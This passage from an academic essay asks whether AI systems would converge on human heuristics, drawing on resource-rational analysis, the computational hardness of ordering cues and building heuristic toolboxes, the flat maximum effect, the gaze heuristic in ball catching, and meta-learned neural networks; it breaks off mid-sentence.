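Other rules depend on hardware less directly, because any machine can run them but they are worth running only if the alternatives are expensive. Resource-rational analysis is a method for working out which strategy is best for an agent when its own computation has a cost. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a brain B in an environment E as the heuristic h, among all those that B can run, that maximises

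E[u(result)] − E[cost].

The first term is the expected usefulness of the decision, and the second is the expected cost of time and mental resources the agent could have spent on something else. In this model, people can count and recall facts but cannot apply Bayes' theorem as a basic operation. Evolution, development and learning have mostly solved the trade-off already, so people use the resulting rule without working it out before each decision.

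For the ten invented cities, the best rule can change when only the penalty for checking cues changes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and checking one cue for both cities loses c points. Take-the-best gets an expected 40 correct answers over the 45 pairs and checks 83 cues. A shorter version stops after the airport and the football club and then guesses.

| Rule | Expected correct | Cues checked | Net value, c = 0.05 | Net value, c = 0.18 | Net value, c = 0.25 |
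|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 40 | 83 | 35.9 | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| Airport and club, then guess | 38 | 69 | 34.6 | 25.6 | 20.8 |
| Tallying | 36 | 180 | 27.0 | 3.6 | −9.0 |
| Guessing | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Three agents that have the same cities, cues and goal but need different amounts of effort to use the cues should therefore use three different rules. The same reasoning applies to the example with five uncorrelated cues, where shrinking the weights correctly at 40 observations lowers the squared error by about 0.017 compared with counting the cues equally. A person should count the cues equally if working out the shrinkage takes more effort than that improvement is worth, but a computer that can do it with almost no effort should shrink the weights.

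Lieder and Griffiths took their standard from artificial intelligence, where researchers call a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same architecture. This definition makes the best program relative to an architecture, which goes against the idea that hardware changes little about which rule is best. How much hardware matters in practice depends on how much the computing resources each rule needs differ between architectures.

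The assumptions about the mind's limits are also the least certain part of the method. Lieder and Griffiths recommend that researchers revise them when the predictions fail, until the model fits or they run out of plausible limits to add. A researcher who can adjust these assumptions can explain many rules after the fact. A critic could make the same objection to ecological rationality, where researchers can adjust the environment instead. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

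Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on a gambling task in which the player chooses ten times between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs. The player has to balance trying both machines against staying with the one that seems better. To test the effect of limited storage, Binz and Schulz set in advance how much information could be used to store each network's connections, from 1 to 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They otherwise gave every network the same kind of training on the same kind of problem.

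The networks with fewer than 100 nats tended to choose the machine with the higher estimated payoff, but with a lot of randomness. Above 100 nats, the networks had a stronger tendency to choose more randomly when they were less sure about the payoffs. From 1,000 nats upwards, they also gave some preference to the machine they knew less about.

Changing only the capacity was enough to change the rule. The networks also matched people better than standard exploration rules did, giving the best fit for 32 of 44 participants. Their limit is on storage, not speed or energy, so it reflects only one way in which a brain differs from a computer. Bounded meta-learned inference, a related method, applies the same kind of limit to networks that learn to compare two options.

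### Limits that machines need not share

Machines also have costs, such as chips and electricity, but their limits can be very different from people's. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. People live for less than a million hours, think with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy what they have learned directly into another brain. Engineers can give a machine more data and processors, and copy what it has learned to another machine.

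Griffiths notes that someone talking continuously at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say as many words as were used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The limit on people's time matters most for heuristics because it limits the data they can learn from, and a learner with little data needs strong assumptions. Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people such assumptions, roughly as pretraining gives them to a machine.

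His example of limited computation is the Rubik's cube. Computers have shown that no scrambled cube needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions come from an enormous table and follow no pattern a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their method fits in a booklet. Computers and people face the same cube with the same goal, but the human method is good only for someone who cannot store the table.

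*Less is More* (2025) describes the same contrast in terms of energy. The brain has a small energy budget, which limits how much information people can keep in mind. Large language models respond quickly because they run on a lot of parallel hardware, and their training can take weeks. The brain's limits may be useful because they push it towards simple, economical solutions.

Griffiths accepts that machines can face these limits too. A program that has to adapt to a new user has little data, because the user may give up on it if it learns slowly. His closest match to the human condition is a space probe that must make its own decisions with limited power and a slow connection to Earth. Its best rules might resemble a person's more than those of a program in a data centre, even if the probe and the data centre use the same kind of chip. On his account, how much data, computation and communication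 an agent has matters, not whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

### Weighing many cues at once

The argument from effort assumes that ignoring cues saves people effort, which depends on how the brain combines information. In *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality*, Nordli and Todd acknowledge that their own ecological tradition has usually described heuristics without considering how neurons carry them out. They propose that people apply heuristics using a brain circuit that all vertebrates share and use to string movements into sequences. The circuit strengthens a sequence that achieves its goal, until familiar surroundings are enough to trigger it. If they are right, step-by-step rules may be easy for people partly because of this inherited circuit, and a machine without one would have less reason to use them.

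Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch found evidence that people do not have to go through cues one at a time. Many earlier experiments had used Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information in a box until the participant opens it. Participants under time pressure tended to rely on a few cues, and researchers took this as a sign of limited mental capacity. Glöckner and Betsch suspected that the boxes were responsible. In experiments published in 2008, they showed all the information openly, and people could then very quickly make choices that matched a weighted sum of the cues.

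They explain this with a network in which each cue and each option is a node. Cues strengthen the options they favour, the options weaken each other, and the favoured option strengthens the cues that support it, until the network settles. The model predicts that an additional cue can speed up a decision if it agrees with the others. In 2012, Glöckner and Betsch reported that people did decide faster when added information made the information as a whole more consistent. If people were checking cues one by one, more cues should never have made them faster.

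People may weigh fewer facts when they have to recall them. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer found that participants working from memory used rules like take-the-best more often, particularly when they had learned the facts as words rather than pictures. Looking up a fact takes effort whether it is in a box or in memory, while combining facts already in view may take hardly any.

These findings make it less clear what an AI system would have to converge on. If people judge by a fast weighted sum when all the cues are in front of them, a neural network that adds up weighted inputs may resemble them more than a program that runs take-the-best. But neither the people nor the network would then be using a heuristic, since neither would be ignoring information.

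### Rules that do not depend on saving effort

Defenders of ecological rationality can answer that saving effort was never their main reason for recommending heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument from variance would hold even if thinking took no effort. Under resource-rational analysis, a rule's value would then depend only on how useful its decisions are, and a rule with low variance can still have the highest value when the agent has seen few cases.

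Lieder and Griffiths allow for limited information in a second version of their definition, where the best heuristic is the one with the highest expected value given what the agent knows about its environment. An agent could therefore do best with a simple rule because it knows little, because thinking takes it a lot of time or computation, or both.

More memory and easier communication can give an agent more cases to learn from, which may change the best rule, but extra speed gives it no new cases. Suppose that 25 people each see 40 different cases of the five-cue problem and don't share them. Each does better with equal weights than with regression. If 25 copies of an AI system see those cases, 40 each, and pool them, they have 1,000 observations, and regression adds only about a tenth as much error as equal weights. People can also pool their cases by writing them in one table, as scientists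 do, but copies of a program can do so automatically.

Some experience cannot be pooled in this way. If 25 copies of a system invest in the same 25 assets, they all see the same history of returns, so together they are no closer than one copy to the 3,000 months of data that the mean-variance portfolio would need to outperform 1/N.

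## Finding a heuristic that fits

Even an agent with plenty of cases has to work out from them which rule to use. The search premise of the convergence argument is that an AI system will do this by learning. In most comparisons so far, researchers chose the rules and measured how well each did. This can show that a good rule exists, but not that an agent would find it.

### Evolution, learning and copying

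In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish several processes that fit behaviour to an environment, including genetic evolution, individual learning and cultural evolution. Genetic evolution works over many generations, while learning changes one agent through feedback. Culture lets people adopt a rule from others without understanding why it works, as when hunters copy the techniques of someone they respect.

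AI systems can acquire heuristics in ways similar to people. Training corrects a system's errors, which is a form of learning, and developers who train many versions and keep the best one are doing something like natural selection. A system trained on human writing can also pick up the rules of thumb that people describe there. But if it got its heuristics that way, its resemblance to people would not show that the environment leads different minds to the same rule. The convergence argument therefore depends on heuristics acquired through learning and selection.

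Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues, in *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, tested whether evolution alone could produce a good toolbox of heuristics and a rule for choosing among them. They imagined an environment with ten yes/no events and 50 possible actions, one of them right in each situation. Even among small toolboxes, there are then about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> possibilities, and a random one has about a 2 in a billion chance of being right at least half the time. With 500 individuals and a new generation every 15 years, they calculated that a toolbox this accurate would take more than 10 million years to appear.

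This calculation treats every individual as a fresh random draw, but natural selection builds on earlier improvements. Otworowska and colleagues also simulated selection, and even the populations that survived were right in fewer than 8% of situations on average. But selection was weak. In one version, an individual that was never right had a 65% chance of surviving to reproduce, compared with 81% for one that was right half the time. The study shows only that evolution can fail to find a good toolbox. The researchers leave open that learning could do better, but suspect that the learning process would then not be simple.

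### The best order of cues

An agent that uses a rule like take-the-best has to decide in which order to look up the cues. Ten cues have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A program can avoid trying every order because the errors a cue adds depend on which cues come before it but not on their order, so it can work through sets of cues instead. According to *Randomized Algorithms*, Yee and colleagues in 2007 described a program for small problems, whose running time still grows exponentially, and proposed a heuristic for larger ones.

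The table shows how long each method would take to find the cue order with the fewest errors on known cases, assuming a computer that checks a billion orders, or a billion ways of adding a cue to a set, per second.

| Cues | Possible orders | Trying every order | Working through sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.004 seconds | 0.000005 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 77 years | 0.01 seconds |
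| 50 | 3.0 × 10<sup>64</sup> | 10<sup>48</sup> years | 11 months |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10<sup>157</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>141</sup> years | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> years |

Even the better method becomes impractical with enough cues, because each extra cue roughly doubles its work. A machine a thousand times faster could handle fewer than ten more cues in the same time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which someone can quickly check a proposed solution, as one can check a cue order by counting its errors. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though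 nobody has proved it.

If they are right, the limit applies to brains as well as computers. It concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and it covers any process that an ordinary computer could imitate without a huge increase in steps. A brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, but a fixed number of neurons can only speed up the work by a fixed factor, as a faster chip would.

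Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that finding the best cue order is NP-hard. They showed that a fast method for it would also solve the minimum vertex cover problem, which is like placing as few guards as possible at crossroads so that every street has a guard on at least one end. In their construction, each crossroads becomes a cue, and there is one extra cue. Each street becomes a comparison that comes out right only if the cue for at least one of its ends comes before the extra cue. Each crossroads cue placed before the extra cue causes one error, so the fewest possible errors equal the fewest possible guards. For five crossroads in a ring, both numbers are three.

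They also proved that no fast method can guarantee an error count within any fixed multiple of the minimum, even 100 times, unless every problem in NP has a fast method. The obstacle is computation rather than data, because the number of cases a learner needs grows only in proportion to the number of cues.

Finding the best cue order is easier when some order makes no errors on the known comparisons. A greedy method that always takes the cue with the fewest errors on the comparisons still undecided will then find such an order. Take-the-best, which looks up cues in order of validity, can miss a perfect order. In an example from Schmitt and Martignon, three cues have validities of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and looking them up in that order gets one of four comparisons wrong. Swapping the last two cues gets all four right.

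But these results concern comparisons whose answers the learner already knows. When an agent has seen few cases, the order that fits them best may not predict new ones best, as with greedy take-the-best on the German cities. The difficulty of finding the best-fitting order therefore matters less than it seems.

### Adapting a whole toolbox

Different tasks suit different heuristics, so an agent needs to fit a whole toolbox to its environment. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) argue that this fitting makes ecological rationality intractable. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had rejected some Bayesian models of the mind because those models require NP-hard computation. Heuristics are easy to carry out, but fitting them to the environment is NP-hard too.

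Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain events present and certain actions that would be satisfactory. Each heuristic is a list of questions about events, with an action to take at the first question that applies. The ecological rationality of a toolbox of heuristics is the share of situations in which it yields a satisfactory action.

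With 40 events and ten actions, there are about 6 × 10<sup>86</sup> possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that a large number of options doesn't by itself make a search hard. Take-the-best, for example, chooses among the 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders of 20 cues just by sorting the cues by validity. The proofs therefore matter more than the count. They show that finding a good enough toolbox is NP-hard for any minimum success rate above zero.

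Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good toolbox of heuristics remains NP-hard even in an environment where one definitely exists. Their example is the rule that the famous player will win the match. A strong link between fame and winning makes the rule accurate but does not help anyone discover it.

Adapting a toolbox is hard even when the environment changes slowly. Suppose an agent has a good toolbox and its environment changes by a single event, situation or action. If a fast method could always repair the toolbox, the agent could start with a tiny environment and add to it piece by piece, repairing the toolbox each time, and so quickly find a good toolbox for the full environment. Finding one from scratch is hard, so the repair must be hard too. A small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, and an agent that makes only small improvements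 can get stuck with one far worse than the best.

A defender could reply that evolution must have been lucky, since people evidently have good heuristics. Rich and colleagues compare this to explaining 100 tails in a row as luck with a fair coin, which is possible, but anyone would first check the coin. They also point out that researchers choose the tasks on which heuristics succeed, and that these tasks cover a small part of what people do. They conclude that the theory is incomplete until someone explains what made the search feasible, not that people lack an adaptive toolbox, and they accept that Bayesian theories have the same gap.

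### How much an approximate answer loses

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works in every case, but there may still be one that works in the cases an agent meets. *A Theory of Universal Learning* describes a similar criticism, that the standard theory of learning is too pessimistic because real data are rarely the worst possible. That criticism concerns the number of examples, not computing time.

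Rich and colleagues agree that unusual cases may make the problem hard, and want researchers to find restrictions that remove the difficulty. Some are already known. Schmitt and Martignon show that finding the best cue order is easy when no object lacks more than one cue and the known comparisons are consistent, but NP-hard if objects can lack two cues. The two doubt that the restrictions they studied are the ones that hold in practice. Requiring toolboxes to be small also causes part of the difficulty. Ronald Rivest showed in 1987 that if some list of questions handles every known case correctly, a fast method will find one, as long as the list's length isn't limited.

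An approximate cue order can also do nearly as well as the best one. The four cues for the ten invented cities can be ordered in 24 ways. If half of the guesses on ties are right, the best orders, including take-the-best's, get 40 of the 45 pairs right, a random order gets about 36, and the worst gets 33. Even the worst does much better than guessing, because every order gets 30 of the dominated pairs right. Simple dominance was also common in Şimşek's datasets with yes/no cues, so a poor order often does limited harm there too.

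The result about multiples of the fewest errors is also less damaging than it sounds. If the best order makes one error in 1,000 comparisons, an order that makes four times as many is still right 99.6% of the time. This argument works less well against the toolbox results, because they rule out a guarantee of even a modest success rate.

### Learning which strategy to use

People may avoid most of the search by choosing among a few strategies they already know. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a model of this, which they called strategy selection learning. Each strategy has an expectancy q, which reflects how well the person expects it to pay off. With m strategies, the probability of using strategy i is

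p<sub>i</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> / (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + … + q<sub>m</sub>).

After each decision, the payoff is added to the expectancy of the strategy the person used. Suppose that take-the-best and a weighted sum both start with an expectancy of 10, and that take-the-best then earns 30 points and the weighted sum earns 10. The probability that the person uses take-the-best next time is 40/60, or about 67%.

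Rieskamp and Otto tested the model in four experiments in which people made many inferences with feedback, such as which of two companies was more creditworthy. The participants improved considerably. After enough practice, the strategy that best predicted their inferences was the one that performed best in their environment, which was take-the-best where the cue weights were noncompensatory and a weighted sum where they were compensatory.

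This is good evidence that people can match a strategy to an environment. But the model starts with a short list of strategies and doesn't explain where they came from, so it doesn't solve the problem that Rich and colleagues raise. The experiments also gave prompt and accurate feedback. Bhui and colleagues call such environments "kind", as opposed to "wicked" ones, where feedback is late, incomplete or misleading. In wicked environments, a person or a machine can settle on a false belief and keep it, as when someone has one bad experience with a good option and never tries it again.

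A computer can reduce this risk when it learns the right answer after each decision, because it can work out what every strategy on its list would have chosen and score them all. A person who used only take-the-best would have to go back and calculate the weighted sum to compare the two strategies.

### Different approximations to the same problem

Every agent faces the same limit on large problems and has to settle for an approximation, but agents can start from different rules, improve them in different ways and stop at different points. Suppose a satisficer tries cue orders for the ten cities until it finds one that makes at most six errors. Ten of the 24 orders qualify. One is university, airport, club, fast rail. Another is club, airport, university, fast rail. Both make exactly six errors, but they lead to different choices in six of the 45 pairs.

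For smaller problems, agents don't share the limit. A computer can find the best order of 20 cues for known cases in moments, while a person has to use a rough order.

If an AI system only has to find a rule that is good enough, the search premise is easier to accept, but the uniqueness premise is harder to defend because more rules are good enough than are best. For the ten cities, only three of the 24 orders are best.

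## What convergence means, with interception as the test case

The uniqueness premise holds that few rules fit an environment and that the rules humans use are among them. Testing it requires deciding whether two agents count as having converged when their choices match, when their decision rules match, or only when the internal processes that carry out those rules match.

### Choices, rules and processes

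Two agents make the same choices if they pick the same option in every case they both face. They use the same rule if they also follow the same steps, such as checking for an airport first and stopping if only one city has one. They share a process if the mechanism behind those steps is the same too.

Agents can make the same choices with different rules. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best and a weighted sum agree on every pair of options, but take-the-best may stop after one cue while the weighted sum always uses four. Agents can also run the same rule through different processes. A tourist who remembers which cities have airports and a spreadsheet that looks this up in a column can both use take-the-best with the same cue order, but only the tourist can forget whether a city has an airport.

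The convergence argument is that an AI system will arrive at heuristics like those people use, so it requires both to follow the same rule. Matching choices are often weak evidence of this. When one option in a pair dominates the other, they are almost no evidence, because nearly every sensible rule picks the dominant option.

### The flat maximum

Rules that make different predictions can be almost equally accurate. Dawes argued in 1979 that a linear rule with crude weights often predicts nearly as well as one with the best weights, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Lovie and Lovie analysed this in 1986 as the flat maximum effect. If you plot accuracy against the weights, the curve is so flat near its peak that moving some way from the best weights reduces accuracy only slightly.

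The example with five uncorrelated cues shows how broad it can be. Suppose someone has to choose the better of two options drawn at random, and the cues and the noise are normally distributed. If r is the correlation between a rule's score and the outcome, the share of correct choices is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Weights on the five cues | Correct choices | Same choice as the best weights |
|---|---|---|
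| Best: 0.65, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 | 77.1% | 100% |
| All equal | 76.4% | 93.7% |
| Best weights in reverse order | 74.4% | 87.4% |
| All equal, but with the fifth cue counted backwards | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| First cue only | 64.1% | 69.3% |

Replacing the best weights with equal ones lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, and even putting the weights in the wrong order lowers it by less than three. Accuracy drops sharply in the last two rows, where a cue counts in the wrong direction or the rule ignores four cues that each carry separate information.

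A flat maximum makes it hard for an agent to learn which weights are best. The best weights and equal weights disagree on about 6% of pairs, and on those the best weights are right only about 55% of the time. An agent that tracked the accuracy of both rules would need about 5,000 independent comparisons before it could expect the better one to be ahead by two standard errors. A program might get that much feedback, but a person judging houses or job applicants would not. One set of weights is better in that environment, but by so little that two agents could settle on different sets and never find out which was better.

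### Evidence that tells rules apart

To find out which rule an agent uses, researchers need cases on which the candidate rules disagree. Among the ten cities, take-the-best and tallying give opposite answers on six pairs: B and D, B and F, C and E, D and E, E and F, and E and G. Take-the-best picks the city with the airport in all six. A weighted sum using the weights calculated from the cues' validities agrees with tallying on five of these pairs and with take-the-best on E and G. If an agent answered consistently, its answers to these six questions would show which of the three rules it was using.

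Choices alone can never distinguish take-the-best from a weighted sum with noncompensatory weights, but researchers can instead record which facts a person looks up and when they stop looking. A system that receives all the facts at once leaves no such record.

Response times help in a similar way. If people check cues one at a time, those using take-the-best should be quickest on E and F, which differ on the first cue, and slower on H and I, which differ only on the fourth. Those using tallying should take about equally long on both pairs. Comparing these times with a machine's is harder, because a program's speed also depends on its processor and on how its code is written.

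Mistakes can also reveal a rule. In *People Favour Imperfect Catching by Assuming a Stable World*, López-Moliner and Keil (2012) found that people started closing their hand around a virtual ball when it reached a certain visual angle, as though balls were always the same size. This made their timing more precise but caused systematic errors that someone who measured the ball's true size and distance wouldn't make.

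### The gaze heuristic

Catching a ball is the best-known case in which very different agents seem to use the same heuristic. Gigerenzer writes that when a ball is already high in the air, an experienced baseball outfielder fixes their eyes on it, runs, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This is the angle between the ground and the line from the eye to the ball.

The tangent of this angle is the ball's height divided by its distance along the ground. If that ratio stays the same while the height falls to zero, the distance must fall to zero as well, so the fielder and the ball arrive together. (This ignores the height of the fielder's eyes.)

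When the ball is still climbing, the fielder instead runs so that its image rises at a constant rate. Seville Chapman showed in 1968 why this works for a ball without air resistance. Suppose the ball is in the air for T seconds, and a fielder who starts s metres from the batter runs at the constant speed that brings them to the landing point on time. After t seconds the ball's height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the fielder along the ground is s(T − t)/T. Dividing the height by the distance gives

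tan α = gTt / (2s),

where α is the angle of gaze. The tangent therefore grows by the same amount every second.

Suppose that a ball stays up for four seconds and lands 70 metres from the batter. The table gives the tangent for three fielders.

| Seconds after the hit | Starts at 80 m, runs to the landing point | Stands still at 80 m | Stands still at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
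| 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.96 |

The fielder at 80 metres sees the rise slow down, which means that the ball will land in front of them and they should run forwards. The fielder at 60 metres sees the rise speed up and should run back. Neither needs to know the ball's speed, launch angle, mass or air resistance. Gigerenzer points out that these numbers are much harder to estimate than the trajectory equation is to solve.

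The angle doesn't have to rise at a constant rate, however. Any run that keeps it rising but below 90 degrees also ends at the ball, because the distance must still reach zero when the height does. So many different ways of running would work.

### Evidence from players and other animals

Gigerenzer compares the heuristic with the idea that players unconsciously calculate where the ball will land. The two accounts predict different behaviour.

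| | If the player calculates the landing point | If the player uses the gaze heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Runs at full speed | Adjusts speed to the angle of gaze |
| Catch | Waits at the landing point | Catches the ball while running |
| Path | Straight line | Sometimes a slight arc |
| Knowledge | Knows where the ball will land | Doesn't know |

In the experiments he cites, players behaved as the right-hand column predicts. Even experienced players judged a ball's path and landing point poorly but still caught it.

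People also seem to guide their hands while the ball is on its way. In *Prospective Control in Catching*, Ledouit, Casanova and colleagues (2013) report that people move their hands differently when balls reach the same point along different paths. Someone who worked out the endpoint at the start and moved there would have no reason to vary the movement. Researchers still disagree about which information guides the hand.

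According to Gigerenzer, dogs use the gaze heuristic to catch Frisbees, and cameras on hawks' heads showed that hawks use it to catch prey. A hawk keeps a constant angle between its own course and the direction of the prey. This brings it to a point ahead of a moving duck, while always flying straight at the duck could leave it trailing behind. Bats use the same method in the dark, guided by echoes.

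Whether all these animals use the same rule depends on how specifically we describe it. The outfielder and the hawk both hold an angle constant, but the outfielder's angle is measured from the ground and the hawk's from its own course, so a program written for one would not work for the other. The hawk and the bat more clearly use the same rule through different processes, since the hawk sees its prey and the bat hears it.

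### Shared ancestry and separate origins

Biologists call a similarity between species homology if the species inherited it from a common ancestor, and analogy if it arose separately. Gigerenzer mentions both as possible explanations of the gaze heuristic and doesn't choose between them.

A shared rule supports the convergence argument only if separate lineages arrived at it independently, which biologists call analogy. In that case, their environments probably pushed them towards it. If people, dogs, hawks and bats instead inherited the rule from one ancestor, it may have evolved only once, and the four species would count as one case. Natural selection would still have had to preserve the rule, which is some evidence that it suits their environments, but not that another kind of learner would arrive at it.

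There is reason to suspect at least some shared inheritance. The animals in the examples above are all vertebrates, and the brain circuitry that *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality* links to heuristics has hardly changed since their last common ancestor, more than half a billion years ago. They may have inherited only the circuitry and learned the rule individually, but they would still be similar learners.

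Insects would be better evidence, since they don't have this circuitry. Gigerenzer's examples include a study of hoverflies, which chase mates in flight. An AI system that found the rule without copying it from animals or people would be better evidence still. Engineers built a constant-angle rule into the Sidewinder missile, which shows that such a rule can guide a machine but not that a machine would discover it.

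### A planner that runs like an outfielder

Paths that match the heuristic's predictions may still come from a different process. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues simulated a fielder that plans its movements instead of following a rule of thumb. It has a model of how balls fly and keeps an estimate of the ball's position and of how uncertain that estimate is. At every step it works out the sequence of movements that best balances catching the ball against effort and uncertainty, makes the first movement, and plans again.

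The researchers simulated an experiment with people in which a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from the landing point. The simulated fielder watched the ball throughout and ran in a curve, as people do. The tangent of its gaze angle rose steadily, and its path fitted all four catching heuristics the researchers tested about as precisely as the human paths had.

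This weakens part of Gigerenzer's case. He uses for comparison a player who calculates the landing point once and sprints there, but a planner that saves effort and keeps watching the ball has no reason to do that. The curved run therefore fits both accounts. People's inability to say where a ball will land still counts against the planner, but only if people can report what their brains predict. Belousov and colleagues also cite evidence that people do make predictions, such as where a thrown tennis ball will bounce.

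"Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies" concludes that what looks like a rule of thumb is the optimal solution to the control problem. But the result also helps Gigerenzer, since it suggests that a fielder who follows a simple rule can do about as well as one who plans, with much less computation. It supports the premise that a simple rule works well when it fits its environment, but makes it harder to infer the fielder's rule from the path.

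*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods directly. Some, including the planner of Belousov and colleagues, estimated the positions and speeds of the ball and the fielder and predicted where the ball would land. Others used only viewing angles. In simulations without noise or air resistance, both kinds brought the fielder almost exactly to the ball. The only method that did clearly worse used the same fixed rate of rise for every throw. Success in these ideal conditions did not distinguish the other methods, much as accuracy did not distinguish good sets of weights.

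### When the gaze heuristic stops being best

The gaze heuristic works only if the fielder can watch the ball throughout its flight. Belousov and colleagues also simulated a long pass, where the fielder had to cover about 14 metres in three seconds. Since people run more slowly backwards, the fielder could not reach the ball in time while watching it. The planner made the fielder turn away from the ball, run, and look again once it was close. None of the four heuristics described this run, even in its last moments. Skilled outfielders also sometimes turn away, run to the landing point and wait there.

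A fielder who has looked away can't predict where the ball will land using only the last angle they saw, because balls with different speeds can appear at the same angle and then land in different places.

Reaction time matters too. An outfielder may have three seconds and need about 0.2 seconds to react, so there is time to keep correcting. A baseball catcher behind the batter may have only a fraction of a second. When Belousov and colleagues made the simulated reactions slower and the ball's flight predictable, the simulated player ran straight to the predicted point. When the flight was less predictable, it looked back at the ball several times. It missed if reactions were slow and the flight was unpredictable.

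Höfer and colleagues found that the two kinds of method had different weaknesses. Methods that predicted the landing point did much worse when they had the wrong figure for air resistance, while angle-based methods adapted because they responded to the ball's actual path. Heavy random noise in the ball's flight, the camera and the fielder's movements hurt the angle-based methods most and barely affected the planner of Belousov and colleagues. When noise, wind and delay were all at their worst, both kinds did about equally badly.

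Noise also affected some versions of the angle rule more than others. Höfer and colleagues proved that three earlier versions follow the same strategy and differ only in how they estimate the rate at which the tangent should rise. One of them measures acceleration, which magnifies small errors in the image, and it did significantly worse even with little noise. Two new versions that average speeds over a short time were unaffected by low and medium noise. So two agents using the same heuristic could still need different ways to estimate the rate if one had a worse camera.

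Most ball-catching robots predict the trajectory instead of following an angle rule, according to *No free lunch in ball catching*, but their designers tested them indoors, where throws are short and air resistance matters less. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) describes earlier systems that choose the catching point, the robot's posture and its path in a single calculation. Angle rules have also worked on robots, including a mobile one that caught a balloon.

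A predator also has to respond to the prey's reactions. Gigerenzer reports that birds of prey can adjust their course about 200 times a second, compared with about ten times for a person. Even a hawk that holds its angle constant can lose prey that changes course faster than the hawk can respond. When the target stays still, hawks fly straight at it.

### Learning to catch

Höfer and colleagues also tested whether a learning algorithm would find the angle rule. They gave it 18-pixel images from a simulated camera and a score for how close the fielder ended up to the ball, but no instruction to track an angle. Training started with easy throws, and the algorithm adjusted how much each pixel counted towards speeding up or slowing down.

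The best of nine versions with different inputs compared how the image was changing now with how it changed at the start of the throw. Its weights for the part of the image where the ball appeared were almost the same as those of a hand-built angle rule, and it made the same decision as that rule in 89% of cases. This is evidence that a system that did not learn from human catches converged on a rule, not only on the same choices.

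But the learner had little opportunity to find anything else. Höfer and colleagues restricted it to a fixed weighting of pixels, which ruled out every method that predicts the landing point. They also left out the random noise that favours prediction, and always threw the ball from the same side. They say the experiment doesn't show which kind of method a less restricted learner would find. The experiment supports the search premise under these conditions but can't support uniqueness, because the learner couldn't use the main alternatives.

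Learners may also differ because their movements carry different penalties. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) uses a simpler mathematical model, in which an agent commits to a whole movement at the start. The agent is penalized for effort, for being far from the target along the way, and for missing it at the end. If there is no penalty for being far away, the best strategy is to go straight to where the target will be, or slightly short of it to save effort. If that penalty is large, the best strategy is to chase the target and stay close. Two agents could therefore pursue the same target in the same place and do best with different strategies.

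Vastola and Rajan also show that as the agent improves by trial and error, it tends to learn to reach the target first and to refine its path much later, because errors in the endpoint shrink much faster than other errors in its movement. Two agents that stopped training as soon as they could reliably catch the target might move towards it in different ways.

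## Networks trained without human choices

The algorithm that learned to catch balls could learn little except an angle rule. Researchers can test the search premise better by training a more flexible network on decisions with known right answers, without showing it what people chose. If the network then decides as people do, it can't have learned to do so by copying their choices.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained networks to compare two options without using data on human choices. They used meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Each task had its own hidden weights for four cues and lasted only ten comparisons.

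### Ten comparisons per task

The researchers drew the weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so a cue was as likely to count against an option as in its favour. The cues were numbers, not yes/no facts, and some of them overlapped. If Δ<sub>1</sub> to Δ<sub>4</sub> are the differences between options A and B on the four cues, the probability that A is better is

Φ((w<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>Δ<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>Δ<sub>4</sub>) / (√2 σ)),

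where σ is the size of the noise and Φ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The noise was large enough that a learner close to the ideal would be right 85% of the time on the tenth comparison.

The network predicted which option was better in each comparison and then received the right answer. To make a prediction, it estimated a weight for each cue and the uncertainty of that weight, then put both into a version of the formula above. Training ran for a million steps with 32 tasks each. Binz and colleagues then froze the network's connections, so it could adapt to a new task only through changes in its internal activity.

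Training minimised

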